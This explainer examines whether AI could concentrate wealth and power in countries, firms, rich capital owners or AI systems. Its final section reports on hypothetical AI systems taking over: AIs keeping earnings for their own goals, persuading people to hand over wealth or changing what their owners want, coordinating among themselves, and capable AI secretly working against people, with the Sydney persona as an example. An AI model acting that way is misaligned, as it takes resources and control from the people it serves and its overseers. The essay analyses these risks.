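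The finding that AI models are not concentrated is the least certain. OpenRouter's data covers customers who chose a service that makes switching easy, and about 66% of their activity in July 2026 went to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run. The data leaves out businesses that buy directly from a developer and most people who use a chatbot's own app. Akimitsu also reports an index of about 500 for the organisations that produce frontier models, which has changed little since 2022. That index counts models regardless of how many people use them, so a company with one dominant model would barely affect it.

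### Superstar firms

Well before the AI boom, economists were studying companies that pull away from their competitors. David Autor and colleagues (2020) found that most sectors of the American economy had become more concentrated since the early 1980s, as business moved to a few "superstar firms" with high profit margins. When customers can easily compare products, a slightly better one can win much of the market. This would strengthen the AI loop, because a company with twice the compute may have only a slightly better model but could still win many more customers.

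Later research has found a more mixed pattern. One study that Akimitsu reviews found that national concentration rose from 1990 to 2014 while local concentration fell. When a national chain opens a branch in a town with only one shop, it raises national concentration and lowers local concentration. Another study found that the typical narrowly defined product market became less concentrated between 1994 and 2019.

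Anthropic does not yet have a superstar firm's profits. Its adjusted operating margin was 10% in the first half of 2026, and because customers can switch easily, it could lose them as well as gain them. Kahn (2026) warned in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, while the company is bound to long contracts for compute.

After four decades of superstar firms, no company earns even 1% of world output. A retailer or a search engine can take over its own market, but then it can grow only as fast as that market does, unless it enters new ones. An AI company might escape this limit if its product could do the work of every other industry.

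### What a crash would do

A crash would cut off much of the money the loop needs, but it could still leave the survivors with a larger share of the industry. Suppose five AI companies each have $20 billion of sales. Total sales then fall by 60%, three companies fail, and the other two divide their customers equally. Each survivor still sells $20 billion, but its share has risen from 20% to 50%.

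Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust like those of the railways, unless regulators act first. He argued in an earlier essay, summarised by PYMNTS, that a few firms already control the data, computing power and distribution that AI companies need.

Crashes have been common in industries that had to build a lot at once. Of about 200 such booms studied by Gildea, three in four ended in a bust, and share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak (Warren and Gildea, 2026, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*). American railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and spending on them peaked at nearly 5% of national output, according to Fortune (2026). AI capital spending is about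 half that share by Roth's figures.

AI companies have paying customers, unlike companies in many earlier booms. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure now earns 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. Revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years.

The company with the best model might not survive a crash. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its October level, the payments due over the next year would take 87% of it. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have large profits from other businesses and could buy a failed developer's models and hire its staff. A crash might therefore favour the owners of data centres over the leading developer.

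A crash could also help newcomers, who might buy equipment cheaply. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* casts doubt on this because the conditions that spread the gains of earlier booms are missing, but it suggests that open-weight models could remain useful to everyone after a bust. Either way, a crash would make it harder for a company to outgrow the rest of the world. The two survivors in the example gained a larger share of the AI industry, but their sales did not grow.

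### Leads that change hands

OpenAI had a large head start in users after it released ChatGPT in 2022. By June 2026, Anthropic seemed to have gained an edge over it, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that an early lead in users and revenue does not reliably lead to a bigger one. Chinese developers are also only two to three months behind, by Asia Society's estimate.

The newsletter Forward Future uses the history of earlier technologies to argue that one AI company won't take everything. More than 700 firms entered American carmaking, and by 1941 the industry had consolidated severely, but three large companies and a few independents were left. Much of the value also went to other industries. Petrol had been a nearly worthless by-product of oil refining, but by 1931 American refineries were turning 44% of their crude oil into it. The biggest gains from electric motors went to the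 factories that used them.

Unlike a car, an AI model may be able to help design its successor. The first company to automate AI research could therefore turn a lead of two or three months into a much longer one. The company in Davidson's scenario would need that longer lead before its nine months of doubling could begin.

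## The view that the richest owners of capital will pull away from everyone else

If one company outgrew the rest of the world, its shareholders would get the gains. But the richest people could pull away from everyone else even if no company or country outgrew the others. For that to happen, most income would have to go to the owners of machines, and the richest owners would have to save a larger share of their income than other people do, or invest it better.

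### Piketty's claim and the standard reply

The French economist Thomas Piketty gave the best-known version of this argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He claimed that wealth becomes steadily more concentrated unless governments redistribute it heavily or a shock such as a major war interrupts the process. His reasons were that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on what they own. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Piketty thought this was because the larger ones could hire better managers and choose from more investments.

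*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. The argument depends on the capital share, which is the part of total income that goes to owners of productive assets. The rest, the labour share, goes to workers. Two firms grow 60 to 80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. Capital has usually brought in between 20% and 40% of income in rich countries, so who owns it matters much more. Ownership would matter even more if that share rose towards 100%.

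Most economists replied to Piketty that each extra unit of capital earns less as capital accumulates. A second excavator adds little if there is only one driver, and workers can demand higher wages when there are too few of them to use all the machines. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. One owner can earn more by digging another oasis and selling more water. But if all the owners keep digging, water becomes so plentiful, and its price falls so far, that together they earn less than before.

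### How easily machines replace workers

Whether owners gain or lose from piling up capital depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms raise the amount of capital per worker by about σ%. It follows that when capital per worker, K/L, grows, the return on a unit of capital relative to the wage changes in proportion to (K/L)^(−1/σ). Multiplying by K/L gives the ratio of total capital income to total wages:

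capital share ÷ labour share = c × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where c is a constant. When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive and more capital raises the capital share. Economists then call capital and labour gross substitutes. When σ is below 1, more capital lowers the capital share, and they call the two gross complements.

Suppose an economy produces 90 units a year, of which owners get 30 and workers get 60, and then quadruples its capital per worker. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio of capital income to wages falls from 1/2 to 1/8. If σ is 2, the exponent is 1/2 and the ratio doubles to 1.

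| | Output | Capital income | Wages | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| After, σ = 0.5 | 120 | 13 | 107 | 11% |
| After, σ = 1 | 143 | 48 | 95 | 33% |
| After, σ = 2 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 50% |

Workers gain in all three cases. But at σ = 0.5, the owners' race to accumulate leaves them with four times as much capital as before and less than half their previous income. At σ = 2, their income grows much faster than wages do, which gives them more to reinvest.

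The evidence suggests that σ has been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares. Piketty's evidence to the contrary came from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when capital was scarce relative to output and the capital share fell instead of rising. The economist Matthew Rognlie showed that this pattern reverses if one leaves out housing and corrects for depreciation and prices. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), he also found that housing and higher profit margins account for much of the measured rise in the capital share in more recent decades.

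### What full automation would change

All of these estimates come from economies in which machines need people to operate them. Under full automation, AI and robots could do all economically useful work, so another robot would be useful even without anyone to operate it. Trammell and Patel expect that capital and labour would then become gross substitutes and that capital's share of income would approach 100%. If so, incomes would be about as unequal as the ownership of capital.

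That would be a very large change. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and without wages they would have no income except what others gave them.

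Company shares would also probably gain far more value than ordinary homes, which can't be used to train AI or build robots. Real estate, mostly people's own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, who own just 1% of the publicly traded shares that households hold. The richest 1% own 54% of those shares, and the next 9% own 39%. Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for share ownership is well over 0.9.

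Many people can't buy into the fastest-growing companies. Privately held firms owned 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by 2025. One likely reason for the rise is that more of a firm's value now lies in secret technology, which small savers can't pay experts to assess as large investors can.

By June 2026, Trammell was less worried about this. On Patel's podcast, he guessed that it would keep getting easier for ordinary people to invest in the whole market, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public soon. Anthropic did so in November, but savers who couldn't invest until then missed the company's earlier rapid growth.

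### Saving, returns and risk

If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, all fortunes would grow at the same rate, so inequality would be extreme but would stop rising. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising because people save different fractions of their income and earn different returns.

Suppose two people have equal fortunes that earn 20% a year. One saves 90% of the income and the other saves 60%, so their fortunes grow by 18% and 12% a year. After 50 years the ratio between them is

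(1.18 / 1.12)⁵⁰ ≈ 14

The heavier saver now has 93% of their combined wealth. At a return of 5%, the same saving habits would leave the heavier saver with only about twice as much as the other, so differences in saving matter far more when capital grows quickly. The heavier saver also doesn't have to live modestly for long, because after 27 years, spending 10% of that person's income means spending more than 40% of the other's.

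Someone who spends an entire fortune today can still earn wages and start again, but in a fully automated economy, that person's family might never recover. More saving by the rich could also speed up automation, because it pays for more machines, which move more income to the rich. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes Caballero's model of an economy in which this loop sustains itself.

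Large fortunes may also earn higher returns, partly because some costs are fixed. An adviser who charges $1 million a year takes 10% of a $10 million fortune but only 0.01% of a $10 billion one. Good evidence on returns comes from Norway, where a wealth tax requires people to report what they own. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues studied the tax records of the whole taxpaying population from 2004 to 2015 in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (2020). Annual returns were 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of wealth than for people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Some of that gap probably reflects the cost of debt near the bottom, which matters little for whether the richest pull away. But returns also rose steadily with wealth among people who had more assets than debts, and they rose fastest among the very richest.

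Risk explains part of this. Bach, Calvet and Sodini concluded in a similar study that the rich earn higher returns largely because they take more risk. Fagereng and colleagues agree that risk matters, but found lasting differences between people even in the interest on insured bank deposits, which carry no risk. They think financial knowledge and a talent for business explain some of the rest. Trammell and Patel expect that with AI, everyone with the same budget for investment advice will eventually get equally good advice, which might remove those advantages but would leave the advantage of having a bigger budget.

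How much risk people choose to take would then matter a great deal. Suppose an investor can repeatedly bet a fraction f of their wealth at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning each time. The long-run growth rate per bet is

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

Wealth typically grows fastest when an investor bets 20% of it each time (f = 0.2), which yields 2% growth per bet. An investor who bets only 5% each time typically gains 0.9% per bet. One who bets half each time typically loses about 3% per bet, even though the odds are always favourable, because a 50% gain doesn't make up for a 50% loss. The Kelly rule is to bet the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, the people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who starts far behind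 to take even more risk, even though they will probably go bust, because they have no other hope of catching up.

Some rich people have always wanted to accumulate without limit, but they haven't taken over the economy so far. Their heirs often squandered the money, or their foundations gave it away. On the podcast, Patel suggested that it was also hard to keep up with the economy before index funds existed, because a family that missed the few companies responsible for most of the growth fell behind. A family can now invest in the whole stock market through an index fund, but that only lets it keep pace with the market. To outgrow other investors, it would still have to save more than they do or find better investments.

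### How far labour's share could fall

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and the supply of compute kept growing. Some work, probably including energy production, is a bottleneck, which means the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, which means the economy can grow without expanding it. Restrepo finds that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them and may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

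In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's total compute, H is the compute needed to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). H stays the same while Q grows, so labour's share tends towards zero.

This could take a lot of compute. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ calculations a second, and that of one human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. If replacing one worker took 10¹⁶ calculations a second, replacing four billion would take 4 × 10²⁵. Computing capacity would have to grow 40,000-fold from Restrepo's figure before the labour share fell to half, and about another 100-fold before it fell to 1%.

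Total wages would not fall in this model. A group of workers could always set up a town without AI and produce what they produced before, so competition should keep total wages at least as high as they would be in such a town. But the town would need land and energy, and might have to outbid AI companies for them. Workers with a particular skill could also see their wages fall sharply once computers could do the last task that made the skill scarce.

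Workers could therefore keep their current standard of living even as their share of income shrank to almost nothing, but the owners of compute would outbid them for beachfront land or political advertising.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. Unless machines become perfect substitutes for people, the share can reach 100% only if capital grows without limit. People will add capital only while the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year as better models replace it, and savers might want another 3%, so capital would have to earn 33% a year before depreciation, however much of it there already was. If the return ever fell below that, people would stop adding capital, and its share might settle at 70% or 80%. Fast progress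 makes machines better at replacing workers, but it also raises the required return by making older machines obsolete sooner.

Machines that could copy themselves within a year would easily clear a 33% hurdle, at least until land or energy ran short. Even a capital share well below 100% could make incomes very unequal. The richest 1% of Americans own about a third of the country's wealth. If they earned only average returns and the capital share settled at 75%, they would receive about a quarter of all income from their capital alone.

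Albrecht's argument does more to weaken the idea that some owners will outgrow others. Suppose accumulation stopped because the return after depreciation had fallen to 3%. After 50 years at that return, an owner who saved 90% of income would be only about 1.6 times as rich as one who started with the same wealth but saved 60%. At a return of 20%, the first owner would be about 14 times as rich. The richest owners could therefore pull away quickly only while capital earned much more than it does today.

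### Paying for a human

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues that people might go on paying other people even if machines could do everything. Starbucks, for example, automated more and more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop. Imas expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, which includes jobs such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, where customers pay partly for a human's involvement. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, because food became cheap and people spent their extra money on other things. He thinks AI could cause a similar shift by making everything that machines can produce cheap.

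Households in the top fifth of American incomes spend 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, but the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bidding for art prints valued a human artist's print 44% more if it was the only copy, and a print made with AI 21% more. This shows that people value human work differently, at least in art, where the artist's identity has always mattered. It is weaker evidence about what they would pay for a human accountant. Imas claims only that labour will keep a substantial share of income, and accepts that this share may be smaller than it is now.

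In theory, even a mild preference for human services could have an enormous effect. Trammell showed this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), with a person whose satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human services L is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can give this person up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services, but each extra unit adds less. If L stays at 1, the share of spending on human services rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10, by which point machines are so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing.

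Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall, mainly because AI would keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People have since found many other things to buy, and singers still earn a tiny share of total income. Human company also takes time, so someone with a much better machine-made alternative might turn down a concert even if the ticket were free.

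Imas thinks singers and ballerinas are the wrong comparison. On Patel's podcast, he said AI could take over a doctor's paperwork, for example, while patients still paid to hear a diagnosis from a person. By his count, the sectors where human contact matters already employ nearly 50 million Americans. That count is a better guide to the sector's size than singers' earnings, but it includes many workers whose customers may care only about the result.

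Concentrated wealth makes the disagreement harder to settle, because the preferences of the richest would have the most influence on what the economy produces. Suppose one owner likes concerts and another always wants more data centres. The second saves more and ends up with most of the wealth, so the economy mostly builds data centres. Imas replied that people usually seek wealth to win admiration, and that industrialists of the past used theirs to build libraries. He had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptions would be enough to produce this outcome. Human services could keep many people in work, but they wouldn't stop the most determined savers from growing richer than the other owners.

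### Top wealth in 2026

The richest Americans have recently been pulling away even from other rich people. According to Federal Reserve data reported in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026), the top 1% hold their largest share of household wealth since the series began in 1989, while the bottom half hold 2.3%. *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (Ensign and Lahart, 2026) found that the top 0.1% had about $28 trillion, or 15% of the total, at the end of June.

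The wealth of the top 0.1% of Americans has more than doubled since the end of 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*). That is about 12% and 8% a year. If both rates lasted, the ratio between the two groups' wealth would double roughly every 21 years. But the poorer half of Americans had the largest percentage gain of any group, thanks to rising house prices and pandemic relief, so their share of wealth rose too. They still have only about $4 trillion between them because they started with so little.

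A longer series by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman puts the top 0.01%'s share of American wealth at 12.1% in 2025, compared with 10.4% in 1929. The 2025 share is a record, but only slightly above the 11.8% the same group held after the First World War (Wilkins, 2026, *Wealth Inequality Hits Worst Point in American History*).

The research firm Altrata counted fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide, with $15.1 trillion between them. *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the group Altrata calls superbillionaires, now 29 people, holds more than a quarter of that wealth, up from 7% in 2017. Part of that rise may come from new members joining the group. The Swiss bank UBS has a higher total, $19.7 trillion. *Billionaires Pocket a 25% Raise in a Single Year. Where’s Yours?* (Hartmann, 2026) reports UBS's estimate that billionaires' wealth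 grew by nearly 25% in a year.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. The Business Index's *29 Superbillionaires Now Control A Quarter Of All Billionaire Wealth* (2026) links the largest fortunes to AI and reports that median wealth fell over the same period. *29 People Now Control 27% of All Billionaire Wealth* (South, 2026) reports that concentration among billionaires changed more in two years than in the previous decade, which fits the timing of the AI boom. But the number of American billionaires has almost doubled since 2015 and their combined wealth has tripled, so the trend began well before the boom. Shares and mutual funds accounted for about $10 trillion of the top 0.1%'s $14.5 trillion gain since 2019, according to the Federal Reserve. Some of those shares are in companies that have little to do with AI, so AI's contribution through the stock market must be smaller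 than $10 trillion.

Trammell and Patel's argument also requires machines to replace workers, but the studies Imas reviewed in June 2026 found almost no effect of AI on employment, apart from slightly slower growth in jobs for junior programmers. So far, AI has probably enriched the largest owners of capital mainly by raising what investors expect companies to earn, and those gains could disappear if the profits don't come.

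## The view that AI systems will outgrow humans

In the three views so far, the winners are people, whether a country's citizens, a company's shareholders or the richest owners of capital. But people as a whole might also lose ground to AI systems, which would control more and more of the world's resources.

How much power people would lose depends on who owns the AI and who directs it. Suppose an investment fund lets an AI choose which shares to buy and sell. If the fund's managers set the AI's goals, understand its trades and overrule the bad ones, its gains add to their power. After some years, the trades might become too fast and complicated for anyone to judge, and a manager who overruled them would lose clients to other funds. The managers would still own the AI and collect the profits, but they would no longer direct it. Later still, the AI might keep its earnings in its own account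 and spend them on its own goals, and that wealth would then belong to no human.

The law doesn't treat AI systems as owners today. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the computer scientist David Duvenaud said he doubted this could last if AI systems became the most productive members of society. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that some AI systems might campaign for legal rights. An AI without legal rights could also control property that a willing human owned on paper.

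### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, argues that people could lose control without a sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI plotting against them. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's work, so anyone who runs a company or a country has had to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing.

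Every society so far has depended on human workers, so it is hard to tell how much this dependence matters. It would end if AI could do the work better. People would also find it harder to steer institutions. For example, they could not use strikes to influence a company that had no employees.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and about 60% goes to workers. The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee in any large city because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the customer works too. If AI replaced all these workers, fewer people could afford the coffee, and companies would have less reason to supply it.

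Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies in this direction. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would fall behind rivals whose AI decided faster. A company can also copy a trained AI for the price of more computing power, while a new human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety laws for people, but few such rules apply to AI. Students who expect AI to take over a profession may not train for it, and the resulting shortage of workers makes employers automate sooner.

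Culture has also depended on people, because ideas could spread only through human minds. An idea that ruined its believers therefore tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud gives the extreme example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. AI systems that wrote for and persuaded one another could keep spreading an idea however much it harmed people.

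Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm has been small, and people did much to spread the personality, so this is only a partial example of a culture that doesn't need people.

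Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave even dictators a reason to educate them and keep most of them reasonably content. AI could do the work of officials and soldiers. Duvenaud adds that people who lived on government payments would have plenty of time and a strong reason to campaign for larger ones. A government under such constant pressure might find it easier to reduce its citizens' influence than to satisfy them.

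When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep it in others. Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI. The company's profits rise, while the drivers' union loses members and money. A law requiring a human in every lorry could still save drivers' jobs at other companies, but the company can now outspend the union on lobbying and advertising. If it convinces voters that human drivers are dangerous, politicians repeal the law and the other haulage companies automate too. By the time hospitals want to replace their doctors, the public is used to thinking that machines are safer, and the unions that might have objected are weaker.

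Kulveit and colleagues argue for each of these links but don't measure their strength, on which the outcome depends. If ten lost jobs weaken workers' political influence enough that five more are lost, and those five lead to the loss of another two or three, the losses level off at a total of about 20. If ten lost jobs lead to the loss of another twelve, the losses keep growing. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated such feedback and found that institutions passed the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, but Sahoo assumed the strength of the feedback.

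### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose most of their influence while becoming richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the economy, people might live well on dividends or government payments while nearly all new investment went into computing infrastructure for purposes no human cared about. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural form to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but little influence on the countries around them.

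Absolute disempowerment would leave people unable to meet their basic needs, even in a very rich economy. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop making things for customers with so little money. People might also no longer understand most of the culture AI systems produced, and might become easy to manipulate for goals that were not their own.

Duvenaud expects the early years to be pleasant, because almost everything people buy would get better and cheaper. The dangerous period would come after the machine economy had doubled so many times that land or energy ran short. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use today. If energy use doubled whenever output did, the economy could double about 13 times before it reached that limit. This would take about 300 years at today's growth rate, but 13 years if output doubled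 every year.

He imagines the rest of society coming to see a family living in luxury on an acre of land as criminally wasteful, because the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds. We already accept a mild version of this argument when we defend property taxes for encouraging older people to leave houses larger than they need.

Wiblin objected that the Earth is a tiny part of the resources available in space, so AI systems would lose almost nothing by agreeing to leave people a share of it. Duvenaud asked who would make the agreement. If monkeys live in a forest beside a growing city, a city government can decide to protect the forest, but without one, the city grows one house at a time and whoever lives next to the forest gains by taking a little more of it. An agreement would need an authority that could bind every AI system. Duvenaud expects such an authority to become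 easier to build over time, but people might have little influence left by then.

### Growth for its own sake

Duvenaud thinks people could lose control even if every AI faithfully served the person or organisation that ran it. Competition would select for whatever grew fastest, and the world would come to pursue growth for its own sake.

Suppose half of all companies keep people in charge of important decisions, pay dividends and grow at 10% a year. The other half leave everything to AI, reinvest all their profits and grow at 20%. If the two groups start out equal, the fully automated companies will have almost 99% of the total after 50 years, even if most people had preferred the other kind. Anyone who insisted on human involvement would own a smaller share of the economy each year. Duvenaud says that governments and companies bent on growth would come to see humans as "meddlesome parasites"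 who use up resources and slow decisions. People might come to agree. Once machines performed surgery more safely than humans, he says, letting a human surgeon operate would look as irresponsible as letting a child do it on a visit to a parent's workplace.

Everyone might also have an AI adviser that could predict all this, which Duvenaud considers the biggest reason for hope. But he worries that people can foresee a disaster and still fail to prevent it, as with the First World War, and that a government might not let its citizens have an AI that would help them organise against it.

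Christiano was less worried about institutions that pursue their own ends. A company with 10,000 employees may be cleverer than any one person, but it uses most of its influence to earn wages for its staff and dividends for its owners. He argued that when companies behave badly, it is usually because influential people want them to make more money. The automated companies in the example could outgrow the others only if their shareholders went without dividends for 50 years. Some might do so willingly, but most would probably want to spend some of the money eventually. Christiano's argument is much weaker for a company whose shareholders no longer understand it well enough to give it orders.

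### How spending shrinks the human share

AI systems could also come to own most of the world's wealth without taking anything from people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes an economy in which AI respects human property and both people and AI systems accumulate machines and buildings. The human share of that economy still shrinks towards zero.

*Growth Without Us* (2026) shows how quickly this could happen. Let W be the wealth that people own. They earn a return r on it and consume a fraction c of it each year, so

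dW/dt = (r − c)W

Let T be the total wealth of people and AI systems, growing at rate g. The human share is s = W/T, and its growth rate is the growth rate of W minus that of T:

(ds/dt)/s = r − c − g

If the return on wealth equals the growth rate, r and g cancel, leaving

s(t) = s₀ · e^(−ct)

The share halves every (ln 2)/c years. If people consume 3% of their wealth a year, that is 0.693/0.03, or about 23 years.

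People don't have to be reckless for this to happen. If the return is 10%, they are saving 70% of their income. By the time their share has halved, they are about five times as rich as when they started, so they have lost power relative to AI systems without losing any comfort.

The growth rate does not appear in the result, but faster growth could still speed up the decline, because people often spend a fraction of their income rather than of their wealth. If the return rose to 20% and people spent 60% of it, they would spend 12% of their wealth a year, and their share would halve in less than six years.

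The least obvious assumption is that the return equals the growth rate. Returns have usually been higher than growth. If people earned 5% while total wealth grew at 3%, they could consume 2% of their wealth every year and still keep their share of the total. The two rates would be closer in a fully automated economy where nearly all profits went into new machines.

They would be exactly equal only if every dollar people spent became the savings of an AI system. Imas and Trammell discussed a similar scenario on Patel's podcast. People would buy many machine-made goods, but machines would not buy things like coffee from a human barista, so money would flow out of the human economy and little would flow back.

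If people's spending simply used up resources, AI systems would grow only by reinvesting their own returns. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than r, and the quantity that decays as e^(−ct) would be the ratio of human wealth to AI wealth. This assumption makes a large difference while people still own nearly everything. The table starts with people owning 99% of wealth and consuming 3% of what they own each year.

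| Year | Human share if AI systems save all that people spend | Human share if AI systems only reinvest their returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 22% | 96% |
| 100 | 5% | 83% |
| 153 | 1% | 50% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 20% |

People would therefore lose their majority after 23 years in one case and 153 in the other. If AI systems also invested better than people, which Wiblin thinks likely, people's share would fall faster in both cases. One extra percentage point of return would shorten the first case from 23 years to 17.

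The result fails if AI systems can't own anything, because the money people spend then goes to other people, such as the shareholders of AI companies. It also fails if people earn enough in wages or government payments to cover what they consume. Differences in spending matter too. If a few people owned a tenth of all wealth, consumed almost none of it and earned the same returns as AI systems, the human share could never fall much below a tenth, but those few people would end up owning nearly all human wealth.

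Duvenaud's historical parallel is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what the new industrialists were doing, but most of the new wealth went to others. The comparison shows that owning nearly everything at the start isn't enough to capture most of the wealth created later. However, the industrialists could legally own their factories from the beginning, while AI systems will be able to own factories only if people let them.

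### Could people copy the AI systems?

If AI systems gained a larger share of resources by reinvesting everything, people could do the same. This is the idea behind Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose an AI with its own goals controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If the AI builds robot factories, so does each group, using AI systems that work for people. Since all 100 actors use the same strategy, each should end up with about 1%, leaving people with about 99%.

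Christiano considered this a good enough approximation to start from, though he did not think it was strictly true. He then listed eleven ways it could fail.

The problem he considered most important is that people might not be able to make capable AI do what they want. An AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips can gain influence by building a cleverer AI with the same goal. People can't copy this strategy if every AI that clever turns out to have the paperclip goal. They would have to run their 99 groups with weaker AI or with AI that was secretly working against them.

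Persuasion could also let an AI increase its share of wealth without earning higher returns, if it convinced people to hand over a little of their wealth each year. If an AI serves a woman by doing whatever she wants, a rival doesn't need to defeat it, because the rival can change what she wants. Simple ideologies might also win converts more quickly than subtler values.

AI systems might also be better at working together. If their goals were easy to write down, they could agree on an exact compromise and act as a single group, while the 99 human groups built the same factories twice or argued over who should pay. Christiano didn't expect this to be a large problem. Human groups could divide the proceeds of joint projects fairly and decide later what to do with them. They could also pool their resources and hold a lottery for control of the pool, where a group that contributed 2% would have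 a 2% chance of winning.

The failure closest to the ownership calculation occurs because people want things other than future influence. If the AI invests all of its 1% in gaining influence and people invest only a tenth of their 99%, it invests 1 unit to their 9.9 and ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Scruples may also slow people down. For example, an AI willing to destroy a forest can build there sooner than people who aren't.

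Christiano called the effect of human spending a one-time advantage for AI, but in the ownership calculation the advantage grows every year. The difference depends on whether people keep spending from their investments. If they put a tenth of their wealth into a fund and never withdraw anything, the fund keeps pace with the AI forever, but if they spend 3% of their remaining wealth each year, they keep falling behind. University endowments and family trusts try to limit withdrawals, though most pay out several percent a year.

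People could also win without copying. Christiano pointed out that a majority could tax the minority's savings or stop it from doing something harmful. If AI systems reinvested all their returns and people consumed 3% of their own wealth each year, an annual 1% tax on AI wealth, paid to people, would stop the human share from falling below a third.

A tax like this works only while people control the government that collects it, and Kulveit and colleagues think people might lose that control. The whole assumption has the same problem, because the 99% has to be resources that people can direct. The investment fund whose managers could no longer follow its trades belongs to humans, but its owners couldn't use it to copy anyone's strategy. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason not to fear an AI that starts with a small fortune of its own, but a much weaker reason not to fear that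 people will lose control of the AI they own.

### Would people resist?

Gradual disempowerment also requires that people fail to stop it over many years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that such scenarios treat technology as if it determined what society does, and that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it, such as political movements, boycotts and open conflict. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

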